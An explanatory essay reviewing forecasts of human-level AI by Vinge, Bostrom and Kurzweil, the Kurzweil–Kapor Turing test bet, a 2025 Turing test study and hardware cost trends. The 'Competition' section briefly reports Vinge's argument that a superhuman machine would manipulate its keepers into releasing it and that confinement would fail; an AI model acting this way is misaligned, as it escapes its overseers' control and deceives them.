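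The workshop's attendees were not a fair sample of expert opinion, because people who attend a workshop with that title are unlikely to doubt that thinking machines are possible. Powerful computers also don't always go to AI researchers. *Final Report*, a study of Thinking Machines Corporation's early years, describes how the company shifted from artificial intelligence to scientific computing. According to *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (1995), the company once led the market for parallel supercomputers but filed for bankruptcy protection two years after the workshop.

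### Competition

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so even if all governments were in deadly fear of the result, a country that banned the work would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

Vinge used the same reasoning against proposals for controlling the machines. Eric Drexler, who wrote about molecular machinery, had suggested confining superhuman machines or building rules into them. Vinge replied that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would find "helpful advice" to give them that let it out. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would prefer machines without them.

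Vinge's argument starts from "if it can happen", so it doesn't help predict when, and it assumes that a ban never holds. In 1972 governments agreed to ban biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a huge secret programme, as Vinge would have predicted, but the United States had already given up its own weapons and did not resume making them. How well a ban on advanced AI would hold depends partly on how many others could continue the work. By 2026 only a few companies and states could afford to train a leading model, which makes training easier to police than work that people can do on home computers. Competition did drive companies to build more capable systems, but nobody has tested Vinge's stronger claim that progress would continue even if every government wanted to stop it.

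### Signs that it was coming, and signs that it was not

Vinge named several developments that people should see beforehand. In one, machines would take over "higher and higher level jobs", until only a small elite did truly productive work and the old predictions of mass technological unemployment came true. Machines had begun to take over high-level work by 2026, when AI was doing part of the research at the leading AI companies. But those companies still employed thousands of people, and a machine can do many of a person's tasks without eliminating the job.

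He also expected radical ideas to spread ever faster. He thought the time they took to become familiar had already shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, though he admitted that his own imagination might simply be fading. The idea of the singularity spread more slowly. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the word from the magazine Analog in 1989, six years after the Omni column, and from The New Yorker in 2011. The word may have spread earlier, since the quotations show only that it was in use by those dates. Wired interviewed Vinge about the singularity in 1995, according to Elon University, but even that was twelve years after the column.

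Another sign was that the difficulty of imagining the future would spread from science fiction to other arts. Vinge saw this difficulty often within science fiction, and in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) he estimated that about half of modern interstellar adventure stories had superhuman characters in the background. His estimate is evidence of what writers believed, and he had persuaded many of them himself.

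Vinge expected the final step to surprise even the researchers, and imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". Language model developers had a similar experience when they found that larger models could do things nobody had designed them to do. But he described a sudden awakening, whereas language models improved over several years.

Vinge wrote that if the singularity was not coming, computer hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. Chips would become so complicated that engineers would lack the automation to design better ones. Audio and video products would be superb, but nothing would ever "wake up".

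Hardware performance did not level off then. According to figures Bostrom collected, the speed of the fastest supercomputer rose from 1.5 teraops in December 1997 to 260 in October 2005, doubling about every 13 months. Individual processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers used more of them in parallel. This only weakly supports Vinge's forecast, because engineers kept improving chips with larger teams and ordinary design software, which they could have done even if no computer could come close to matching the brain.

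### Vinge's second thoughts, 2003 to 2010

*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints Vinge's paper with notes he added in 2003. In the notes he still considered the window reasonable, but thought he had missed the strongest argument against the singularity, which was that people might build powerful enough hardware and never learn to organise the parts into a superhuman mind. He proposed a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same fixed amount, so a millionfold increase would add only twice as much as a thousandfold increase.

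AI later followed roughly this logarithmic pattern and still improved quickly. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in 2026 that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms, which helps about as much as doubling the hardware, adds about 4.5 points to an index of AI ability, whatever the starting level. Because efficiency and hardware both grew exponentially, the index rose at a steady rate. A logarithmic law is therefore compatible with human-level machines, provided that each doubling adds enough ability and hardware keeps growing exponentially.

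Vinge's notes recommended watching two trends, progress with large software projects and the use of biological models on massively parallel computers. The second proved well worth watching. In his April 2005 talk he described software much like a language model. He suggested that programming might become a matter of training or teaching, and that computers might at last be powerful enough for neural networks. He expected such software to waste far more computing than even the most wasteful programmers of 2005 did, without anyone being able to say exactly where the waste was.

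Vinge also distinguished two speeds of transition. A soft takeoff would last decades, perhaps more than a century, and leave time for planning. A hard takeoff would take a few hundred hours. He most feared a version in which two states in an arms race handed all human judgment over to their machines in the last few hours. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a hard takeoff as coming without obvious precursors, so the signs he had listed in 1993 would give no warning of it, even though a hard takeoff is where warning is most needed.

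In the same talk he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely non-catastrophic future. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, called the alternative an "Age of Failed Dreams". In this scenario, ambitious software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop buying faster computers that nobody can use properly, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends without reaching a physical limit. By 2040, elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking what happened to the singularity. Hardware progress stops here for lack of demand, whereas in the 1993 version it stopped because engineers could not automate chip design. So far demand has only grown, because neural networks can use almost any amount of computing power and their developers keep buying more.

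The Long Now Foundation (2004) summarises a talk in which the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling observed that 2005 was almost here and the world was "still intelligible". He also thought the singularity had come to seem like an idea from the dot-com bubble, with "no business model". The first complaint was premature, because the period Vinge had forecast had not yet begun. The second was more serious, but companies later found that they could sell AI systems long before these matched people at everything.

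Vinge (2010) gave the same window again and noted that supercomputers had passed 10^15 operations per second, which kept hardware on Moravec's schedule. He died on March 20, 2024 (Locus, *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)*, 2024), more than six years before the window ends.

### Bostrom's two estimates of the brain

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) set out the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. Companies and scientific communities don't qualify, because they are bad at many things any person can do, such as holding a conversation. Some of the human networks that Vinge would have counted as superhuman might therefore not meet Bostrom's definition.

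Unlike Vinge, he showed his arithmetic. He began with an upper estimate of what the brain does:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom rounded this to 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher and might be far lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. For a lower estimate he took Moravec's 10^14. Critics had suspected that the retina, on which Moravec based his figure, was a misleading sample, but Bostrom argued that evolution had probably optimised a simple job like detecting edges more thoroughly than it had optimised thinking. If so, the cortex is less efficient than the retina, and a program could replace it with even less computing than Moravec supposed.

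Starting from 1.5 teraops in December 1997, he calculated when the best supercomputer would reach each figure. He allowed AI researchers up to ten more years to get access to machines that fast, which gives the last column:

| Brain's processing, per second | If speed doubles every 12 months | If it doubles every 18 months | AI laboratories have it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 operations | 2004 | 2008 | 2014–2018 |
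| 10^17 operations | 2015 | 2024 | 2025–2034 |

The later dates match the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17. With 10^17 they would be a year or two earlier.

These dates are less certain than they look in the table. Bostrom thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012, so the lower row extends the trend further than he trusted it. In the slowest case, AI laboratories get their hardware just after the first third of the century, too late to write the software and get from human level to superintelligence within that period.

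In the upper row, 10^14 operations per second is enough only if programmers know how to replace a group of about 1,000 neurons with something much simpler. Bostrom conceded that they might learn this only after building a complete artificial brain. The first human-level machine would then need the higher speed, and the lower one would be enough only for its successors.

### Software from neuroscience and learning

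Bostrom did not expect Cyc to persuade sceptics, since after more than ten years people were still feeding it facts by hand. He preferred to copy the brain's general principles and let the machine learn as a child does. This would require four things:

1. Hardware that is fast enough.
2. A rich supply of experience, which cameras, microphones and robot limbs could already provide.
3. The brain's rules for learning, of which he thought there might be only two or three.
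4. A suitable structure to start from.

Bostrom considered the brain's starting structure the most serious difficulty. If every mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, researchers would have to work out an enormous amount of detail. His best evidence against such specialized circuits was that one part of the cortex can take over the work of another. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, it became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and species, and the changes that made people cleverer than other apes evolved too quickly to include much detailed inborn content.

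Whales and dolphins are a difficult case for Bostrom's argument, because some have a larger cortex than people but, as far as he knew, no abstract language. He answered that the difference might be something simple, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. But if something that simple matters so much, researchers still have to find it, and his evidence doesn't show how long that would take.

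He estimated that all this would take fifteen years, until about 2012. He introduced the estimate as "a wild guess", but by the end of the section he called it "reasonable to suppose". It also conflicts with his earlier remark that the knowledge needed for the cheaper simulation might be available between 2004 and 2008.

Events supported Bostrom's general approach more than the particular route he proposed. Learning succeeded where hand-written knowledge had failed, and one general design of neural network can learn to handle text, images and sound, much as he supposed the cortex does. But this success owed little to discoveries about the brain. Developers used backpropagation, a training method that Bostrom thought would not scale because training time rose so steeply beyond a few thousand neurons. He had also wondered who would supply the correct answers that the method needs, but for a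 language model, the training text already contains them.

### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom thought that superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly. AI systems would help build better ones, and one system could copy what another had learned without repeating the training. Even if the software never improved, a machine would think twice as fast on hardware twice as fast. If hardware speed doubled every 18 months, a machine that began at human speed would think eight times as fast four and a half years later.

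Vinge had already argued against relying on speed alone. He called a fast human-level mind "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Bostrom borrowed the distinction, but his definition of superintelligence requires a machine that is much smarter than the best people in practically every field. Faster hardware alone might not achieve that, so the claim depends on AI systems being able to improve their successors.

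Bostrom also expected the last stage to go quickly because each improvement would be worth far more as AI approached human level, so funding would rise. He expected every earlier step to bring profits or military advantages too, and saw no natural point at which opponents could stop the work. Unlike Vinge, he allowed that strong political opposition might appear near human level, but he doubted that anyone could agree on a ban and enforce it.

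This was a better guide to the 2020s than Moravec's view of what funders would pay for. Companies increased their spending as their systems became more useful, starting well before those systems reached human level. Bostrom also thought that in the short term even very generous funding would buy only a few doublings of computing power ahead of the trend, since a 3-teraops machine on order for the American government cost $94 million.

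### Bostrom's postscripts, 1998 to 2008

Bostrom added four postscripts to the paper. In October 1998 he reported that IBM was to deliver a 10-teraops computer in 2000 for $85 million, which was on schedule or slightly ahead. By August 2000 he thought hardware was improving somewhat faster than expected. IBM was planning a computer called Blue Gene for about 2005 that would perform over 10^15 operations per second. Because it would use many processors rather than much faster ones, he proposed measuring progress by how much computing $100 million could buy.

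In the third postscript, from October 2005, Bostrom wrote that Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. This was less than IBM had planned but more than Moravec's figure for the brain, and it came within the period Bostrom had forecast. He also reported that "no dramatic breakthrough" seemed to have occurred in general AI.

By then a Swiss project, Blue Brain, was trying to simulate 10,000 neurons in detail, using a computer that performed 22.8 trillion operations per second. Bostrom scaled this up to about 2 × 10^19 for a whole brain, a hundred times his original upper estimate. With the 10^11 neurons he had assumed in 1997, the result should be 2 × 10^20. He hoped the project would provide a firm upper limit on the computing a human-level machine needs. Such a limit is little help in estimating the minimum, because a detailed simulation may reproduce much that has nothing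 to do with thinking.

In March 2008 Bostrom explained that he had deliberately chosen the word "case" because one could also make a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent. Citing the paper as a prediction of superintelligence by 2033 therefore overstates what he believed, at least by 2008.

### The missing training time

Blue Gene/L, then the fastest computer in the world, passed one respectable estimate of the brain's computing power, but no human-level machine followed. This shows that the date when hardware matches the brain is a poor guide to the date of human-level machines. It does not refute either forecaster, because Vinge expected the software to come later and Bostrom allowed up to ten years for AI laboratories to get such hardware.

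Bostrom's own plan helps to explain why. Suppose a computer as fast as the brain learns as efficiently as a child. It will need about twenty years to reach an adult's ability, and if researchers have made a mistake in its design, they may have to start again. To finish one attempt in three months, they need a machine 80 times as fast. If speeds double every 18 months, that machine will arrive about nine and a half years later. They need to estimate the training computing, the total number of operations used to produce the system. Twenty years of training takes about 6 × 10^22 operations at 10^14 operations per second, or about 6 × 10^25 at 10^17 per second.

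Neither Vinge nor Bostrom made this calculation. It would have moved the earliest dates in Bostrom's table from 2004–2008 to about 2010–2018, without counting failed attempts or the time AI researchers would wait to use the best machines. Even the later dates depend on a program that learns as efficiently as a child, and language models learn less efficiently than that.

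## Kurzweil's forecasts of 1990 and 1999

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, reached a much wider audience than Vinge or Bostrom, and he tied his forecast to a test that someone could run. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* credits him with the first optical scanner that could read any typeface, which he built into a reading machine for blind people. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he gave a fifty-year range for when a machine would pass the Turing test, and in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted 2029.

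### The range of 2020 to 2070

Kurzweil, in *Passing the Turing Test*, a chapter of the 1990 book, did not expect a machine to pass on any particular day, because Turing had left the rules so vague. He described four levels of success:

| Level | What computers can do | Date given in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arguably match people in narrow fields such as diagnosis or chess | Already reached |
| 2 | Match or beat people in many fields, so that people rely on them | Around 2000 |
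| 3 | Arguably pass the full test, though experts dispute the method | First reports between 2000 and 2010, then decades of controversy |
| 4 | Pass so clearly that no reasonable, informed person doubts it | 2020 to 2070 |

Kurzweil thought that Turing's forecast for 2000 referred to Level 4, and that Turing's fifty years would therefore prove too short by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. This is unfair to Turing, who had predicted success at a much easier test, in which a computer would fool an average questioner about 30 per cent of the time after five minutes.

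The 1990 book also contains the beginnings of a hardware forecast. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, Kurzweil observed that computer memory cost a hundred-millionth of what it had in 1950, so the price had halved about every 18 months. He also estimated that human vision does the equivalent of 100 trillion multiplications per second, about what Moravec later estimated for the whole brain.

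But Kurzweil based his range for Level 4 on his judgment of how long the software would take, not on these figures. He wrote that Level 4 required advanced understanding of language, a vast store of common sense and very subtle methods of making decisions, and he gave no rate of progress for any of them. Since he had no trend to extrapolate, a fifty-year range was reasonable.

The following year, Kurzweil (1991) told the story as fiction in *Machine Intelligence*, a column for librarians written as if from 2020. Researchers in Texas announce that their program TIM has passed the test. Experts object that the judge knew little about AI and had too little time, and TIM becomes an attraction at Disney World. In 2020 a new version convinces Minsky, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent critic of AI, challenges the researchers to use him as the judge.

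The column puts the pass at the very start of the range, and some later accounts leave out the rest of it. History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 1990 Kurzweil chose a year around 2020, and that by 2005 he had revised it to 2029. This makes him appear to have postponed his date, when in fact he had narrowed a range, and had done so by 1999, as the publisher of his later work acknowledges.

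### The calculation of 1999

In the second book Kurzweil estimated the processing of the whole brain by counting its connections:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16

The result is 200 times Moravec's estimate and a fifth of Bostrom's upper estimate. Kurzweil assumed that every connection constantly works at full speed. Most neurons fire much less often than 200 times a second, which would make his figure too high. But a connection may do more than one simple calculation when a signal arrives, which would make the figure too low. Moravec rejected estimates of this kind.

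Kurzweil based his price estimate on special chips for running neural networks. In 1997, $2,000 bought enough of them to do about 2 billion connection calculations per second, a ten-millionth of the brain's total. He assumed that the computing a dollar buys would double every year, so after about 23 doublings, in 2020, $2,000 would buy the equivalent of a brain. His chapter on 2019 gave the price as $4,000, which matches this forecast because a dollar would buy half as much computing a year earlier. He expected an ordinary personal computer, which does such calculations less efficiently, to match the brain's computing capacity in about 2025.

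The date of parity depends heavily on the doubling time and much less on the brain estimate. Parity comes in about 2032 if each of the 23 doublings takes 18 months, and in 2043 if each takes two years. When a sceptic questioned the brain estimate in 2000, Kurzweil answered that an error of a factor of a thousand would delay parity by only nine years, and an error of a factor of a billion by only 26. His arithmetic is right if price-performance keeps doubling every ten or eleven months throughout.

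Kurzweil expected many reports of machines passing the Turing test by 2019, but under rules too lax to satisfy informed observers. By 2029, when on his figures $1,000 would buy the computing power of a thousand brains, he expected computers to routinely pass apparently valid forms of the test. It would then be hard to name anything that people could do and machines could not. He allowed the decade in between for developing the software. Neuroscientists would scan the brain and work out the methods used by many of its specialised regions, engineers would copy those methods, and computers would read everything that people had written.

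Kurzweil had a long series of prices to support his date for hardware, but no comparable data on how quickly scientists discover what a region of the brain does. The last ten years of the forecast were therefore a judgment, as was the range he gave in 1990. His 2005 book still predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, and adds a singularity in about 2045 (AI Impacts, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, 2015).

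### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil justified extrapolating so far with what he called the law of accelerating returns. He argued that an evolutionary process builds on its own results, so order accumulates and the time between important events gets shorter. Once cells existed, evolution could combine them into animals, and once people had tools, they could use them to make better tools. He treated the growth of computing as the latest part of this process. Mechanical calculators had given way to machines built from relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and chips, and computing had kept improving through every change. He expected Moore's law to run out by about 2020 and three-dimensional circuits made of tiny carbon tubes to replace flat chips.

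For life and technology in general, the law is about the time between "salient events", but Kurzweil had no rule for deciding which events are salient. People know more about the recent past and divide it more finely, which can make events seem to speed up. If somebody picks one important event from the last ten years, one from the last hundred, one from the last thousand and one from the last ten thousand, the gaps between them will shrink roughly tenfold at each step towards the present, whatever happened. A scholar who drew up such a list in 1300 would have found events speeding up towards 1300.

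Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested the law another way, by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. A meteor or a nearby burst of gamma rays could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years. The ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution, or a worse Black Death might have prevented the Renaissance. If the law fixed the pace of events, such accidents could not have changed it much, but most historians and biologists believe they could have. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that the law is "almost certainly in error" and works best as a literary device. If it describes only a general tendency, as a defender could argue, it can't support a forecast for a particular year.

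The version limited to computing does much better on this test. Armstrong and colleagues found it hard to imagine a history where technological civilisation lasted another fifty years but computing did not grow exponentially.

The forecast also rests on a real measurement, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. Kurzweil plotted 49 famous machines built between 1900 and 1998. Machines often become famous because they are unusually fast or cheap for their time, so the chart is biased towards the best of each period. A "calculation" also means something different for a mechanical adding machine than for a modern chip. These faults are far too small to explain an improvement of many orders of magnitude. They matter more for Kurzweil's claim that the doubling time had shrunk from three years early in the century to one year at the end. His date for hardware parity relies on the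 one-year figure, and prices after 1999 fell more slowly than he had assumed.

A trend in the price of computing can't be used to forecast machines' abilities without knowing how ability depends on computing, and extra computing had helped chess programs far more than it helped Lenat's Eurisko. Kurzweil answered that engineers would copy the brain, so a machine with the brain's computing power would acquire its abilities too. The law of accelerating returns does not establish that engineers would succeed in copying the brain, or when.

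### How the predictions for 2009 and 2019 scored

Kurzweil made so many predictions for 2009 in the 1999 book that others could measure his accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and worked through as many as they liked, with a minimum of ten. The instructions stressed that a prediction had to be useful to somebody planning in 1999, and counted it as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments:

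| Rating | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not be classified | 58 | 11% |

The volunteers rated about 42 per cent of the predictions true or weakly true. One volunteer assessed all 172 statements and made almost a third of all the assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight changes the shares by only about one percentage point. A separate group, working without random ordering or blinding, was harsher and rated 57 per cent false or weakly false.

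Kurzweil's own scores were far higher. Reviews that he commissioned or wrote rated 102 of 108 predictions as correct (94 per cent), and later 127 of 147 (86 per cent). He added that even the predictions counted as wrong "were not all wrong".

Armstrong and colleagues considered 42 per cent impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. They took it as support for Kurzweil's model of exponential progress in computing, but thought the gap between their score and the one he gave himself showed that he made poor use of feedback. They advised paying more attention to his model than to his judgment. That advice counts against his 2029 date for the Turing test, since the final decade of that forecast came from his judgment. The score is also hard to interpret because nobody asked other well-informed people in 1999 to rate the same 172 statements, so there is no way to tell how many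 were obvious at the time.

The predictions for 2019 were less accurate. In 2020 Armstrong ran a similar exercise in which 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements and rated more than half of them false. Kurzweil had expected keyboards and paper books to be rare, automated driving systems to be installed on nearly all roads, household robots to be everywhere and life expectancy to exceed one hundred. He was right that people would use automatic translation of speech between common languages, and that cameras would be everywhere.

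Kurzweil's prediction about the Turing test for 2019 was among his better ones. He had expected a long period of doubtful claims. In June 2014 the organisers of an event in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test, after it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced a third of the judges in five-minute chats. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking and published a transcript of his own conversation with it. He rejected the claim even though it would have helped him win a bet.

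### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. *Bet 1* (2002) records a stake of $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

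The two men had to supply the rules that Turing left out. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets them out:

1. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people acting for them, each take a seat on a committee and agree on a third member with views between theirs.
2. The committee chooses three judges, and three people whom the judges don't know to compete with the computer.
3. Each judge exchanges text messages with each of the four candidates for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial.
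4. Each judge decides whether each candidate is human, and ranks the four from least to most human.
5. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Its median rank must also equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three people.

The computer and the people may lie about themselves. The people are not allowed to use machine intelligence, whether on a desk or in an implant. Kurzweil wins if any computer passes before the end of 2029.

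The ranking makes the test demanding, because a machine that judges could not tell from a person would be ranked at random and would sometimes fall behind two of the people. A session therefore has at least three trials, but the general rules don't state how many the computer must pass. They also leave the choice of judges to the committee, although a chemist who has never studied AI would set a very different test from a researcher who knows exactly how language models fail.

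Kapor argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* (Kapor, 2002) that people's bodies, senses and emotions shape everything they think and talk about. A computer has none of these, so a clever judge determined to expose it could do so by asking about human experience. Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam, which he thought depended on recalling facts. But he believed that most human knowledge is tacit, acquired through experience and never written down. He therefore expected a judge to notice that a machine that had only read books was like an idiot savant.

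Kurzweil repeated his argument from 1999 that hardware would be powerful enough, scientists would reverse-engineer the brain, and a machine with human abilities would then educate itself by reading. Kapor replied that nobody knew whether information processing was all that mattered in a brain. Earlier scientists had compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, and he expected the comparison with a computer to become outdated too.

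Language models have weakened Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge, as they have Lenat's similar belief that text leaves out common sense. People have written an enormous amount about hunger, grief and the feeling of cold water, and a model can learn from it how somebody who has felt these things would talk. The rules also allow the machine to invent a childhood, so it needs only a convincing account of human experience. Kapor had better reason to doubt Kurzweil's route, since language models owe little to discoveries about the brain.

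### The experiment of 2025

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 284 people, some of them students and the rest paid online participants, as judges or human competitors. In each round, a judge had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a machine on a split screen, then decided which was the person. If judges could not tell the two apart, they would choose the machine half the time.

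Jones and Bergen tested two leading language models with only basic instructions to convince the judge that they were human. They also tested the models with added instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included an older language model and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions.

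| Machine | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the real people did. This 2025 result easily met the standard in Turing's 1950 forecast, 25 years later than he predicted.

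The result is weaker evidence of general intelligence. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making the model more capable. Judges evidently responded largely to style and expected a machine to be polite, formal and well informed. Almost a quarter of them took ELIZA, which understands nothing, for the human over a real person, so five minutes was not enough for many judges to identify even an obvious machine.

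The bet's rules are much stricter:

| | Jones and Bergen | Kurzweil and Kapor |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five minutes, shared between both candidates | Two hours with each candidate |
| Judges | Students and paid participants | Three people chosen by the committee |
| Candidates | One machine and one person | One machine and three people |
| Passing | Judges choose the machine at least as often as the person | At least two judges call it human, and it ranks at least level with two of the people |

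In two hours, a judge can return to earlier answers, teach the candidate a new game, or ask for something that no ordinary person could do. A machine could fail by showing that it knows too much. Its developers would have to train it to hide most of its abilities for hours, which has little commercial value, so companies may not have tried very hard. A failure under these rules would then be weak evidence of whether machines had reached human level at useful work.

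The bet still appears undecided in December 2026, three years before its deadline. One trader on the prediction market *AGI When?* noted that the 2025 experiment fell far short of the market's two-hour standard, but still considered it strong evidence that a machine would soon pass a full test. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 525 people have answered Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and they give Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. For a similar test with long interviews and judges who try to expose the machine, the site's forecast is May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

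## Forecast and actual computing power

Kurzweil's bet runs until 2029, but most of the dates forecasters gave for hardware have passed, so price records show how accurate those forecasts were. The comparison has to allow for inflation, since $1,000 in 1988 bought as much as about $2,650 in 2024. It also depends on the length of the numbers the computer uses. The standard supercomputer benchmark uses numbers 64 binary digits (bits) long, graphics programs mostly use 32, and neural networks can use 16 or fewer. Shorter numbers need less circuitry, so a chip can process more of them per second. They are probably fair to use in a comparison with brains, because Bostrom allowed only 5 bits for each signal between neurons.

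### When 10 and 100 teraops became affordable

In his 2004 account, Moravec reports that Virginia Tech connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers for about $6 million (about $3.8 million in 1988 dollars) and measured their combined speed at over 10 teraops. *Mind Children* had forecast that $10 million would buy that speed before 2010. If prices were halving every 18 months, $10 million would have been enough in about 2002, and the same amount would have bought 100 teraops by about 2007.

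The $1,000 machine depended on graphics processors, chips that perform many simple calculations at once and first sold in large numbers for video games. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, collects their speeds and prices. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) divides a chip's theoretical peak speed at 32 bits by its purchase price in 2024 dollars, leaving out electricity and cooling. In a chart of these data by Steven Ponce, the best card of 2008 gave about 500 million operations per second per dollar and the best card of 2022 gave over 50 billion, a hundredfold gain in 14 years, or a doubling about every two years.

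On this trend, $1,000 in 1988 dollars bought 10 teraops in about 2014. Moravec had expected this in 2030. AMD released a card in 2014, the Radeon R9 295X2, which ran at about 11.5 teraops and cost $1,499, or about $750 in 1988 dollars. These figures are more generous than Virginia Tech's, which measured a whole working system at 64 bits. If the two sources are combined, a dollar bought 500 times as much computing in 2008 as in 2004, but most of that jump comes from the change in what they count. Even at 64 bits, the 1988 forecast came true about 11 years early, in about 2019, when three AMD Radeon VII cards offered 10 teraops for $2,100.

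Moravec forecast in 1998 that $1,000 would buy 100 teraops in the 2020s. That is about $1,925 in 2024 dollars, which buys roughly 100 teraops at 32 bits at the 2022 rate in Ponce's chart. At 16 bits, a single Nvidia card with special circuits for neural networks passed 100 teraops in 2018 for about $1,000. However, Moravec counted in MIPS, the ordinary instructions of a general-purpose processor, and a good desktop processor of the early 2020s ran at very roughly a million MIPS, a hundredth of what he forecast. So the forecast came true in 2018, in 2022 or not yet, depending on which operations are counted. The 32-bit figure seems the fairest, because Moravec based his estimate on detecting edges in images. That task repeats the same simple arithmetic at every point, which graphics processors do very well.

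| Forecast | Hardware | Expected | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff 1985 | A machine equal to a brain for $10,000 | 2025 | About 2014 at 32 bits, if the brain does 100 teraops |
| Moravec 1988 | 10 teraops for $10 million | Before 2010 | About 2002 at 64 bits |
| Moravec 1988 | 10 teraops for $1,000 | 2030 | 2014 at 32 bits, 2019 at 64 bits |
| Moravec 1998 | 100 teraops for $1,000 | 2020s | 2018 at 16 bits, 2022 at 32 bits |
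| Bostrom 1998 | 100 teraops in the fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 | 2005 at 64 bits |
| Bostrom 1998 | 250,000 teraops in the fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 | 2020 at 64 bits (Japan's Fugaku) |

All six forecasts were on time or too cautious, but Solomonoff's succeeded only because two large errors cancelled out. He guessed that hardware equal to a brain cost $10 million in 1985. The Cray-2, a 1985 supercomputer, cost more than that and performed about 2 billion operations per second, so 100 teraops would have cost at least $500 billion. He also assumed that prices would halve only every four years. If he had started from the true price and kept that rate, he would have expected hardware equal to a brain to cost about $500 million in 2025, instead of $10,000.

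More recent prices come from Epoch AI, which divides the total speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to 2025, the computing power a dollar bought grew by about 49 per cent a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation of chips. At the end of 2025, 100 teraops at 16 bits cost about $1,140, or roughly $570 in 1998 dollars. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so this is the price of a fraction of one.

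The doubling time of 18 months that many forecasters used is thus close to the recent rate. Kurzweil's one year was too fast.

### Running a mind and producing one

Hardware parity is about running a finished program. Producing the program takes computing too, and for language models it takes far more.

In 1988, Moravec put the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations per second. A machine running at that speed would perform about 3 × 10^20 operations a year. A large training run of the early 2020s used about 10^25 operations, which would take that machine some 30,000 years.

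The computing requirement grew quickly across OpenAI's models. The operation counts below come from Bhatia (2026), *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, and the times assume that the machine runs without stopping and wastes no operations.

| Model | Year | Operations in training | Time at 10^13 per second | Time at 10^14 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 3 weeks | 2 days |
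| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10^21 | 16 years | 19 months |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 8,200 years | 820 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67,000 years | 6,700 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Nearly 10^27 | 3 million years | 300,000 years |

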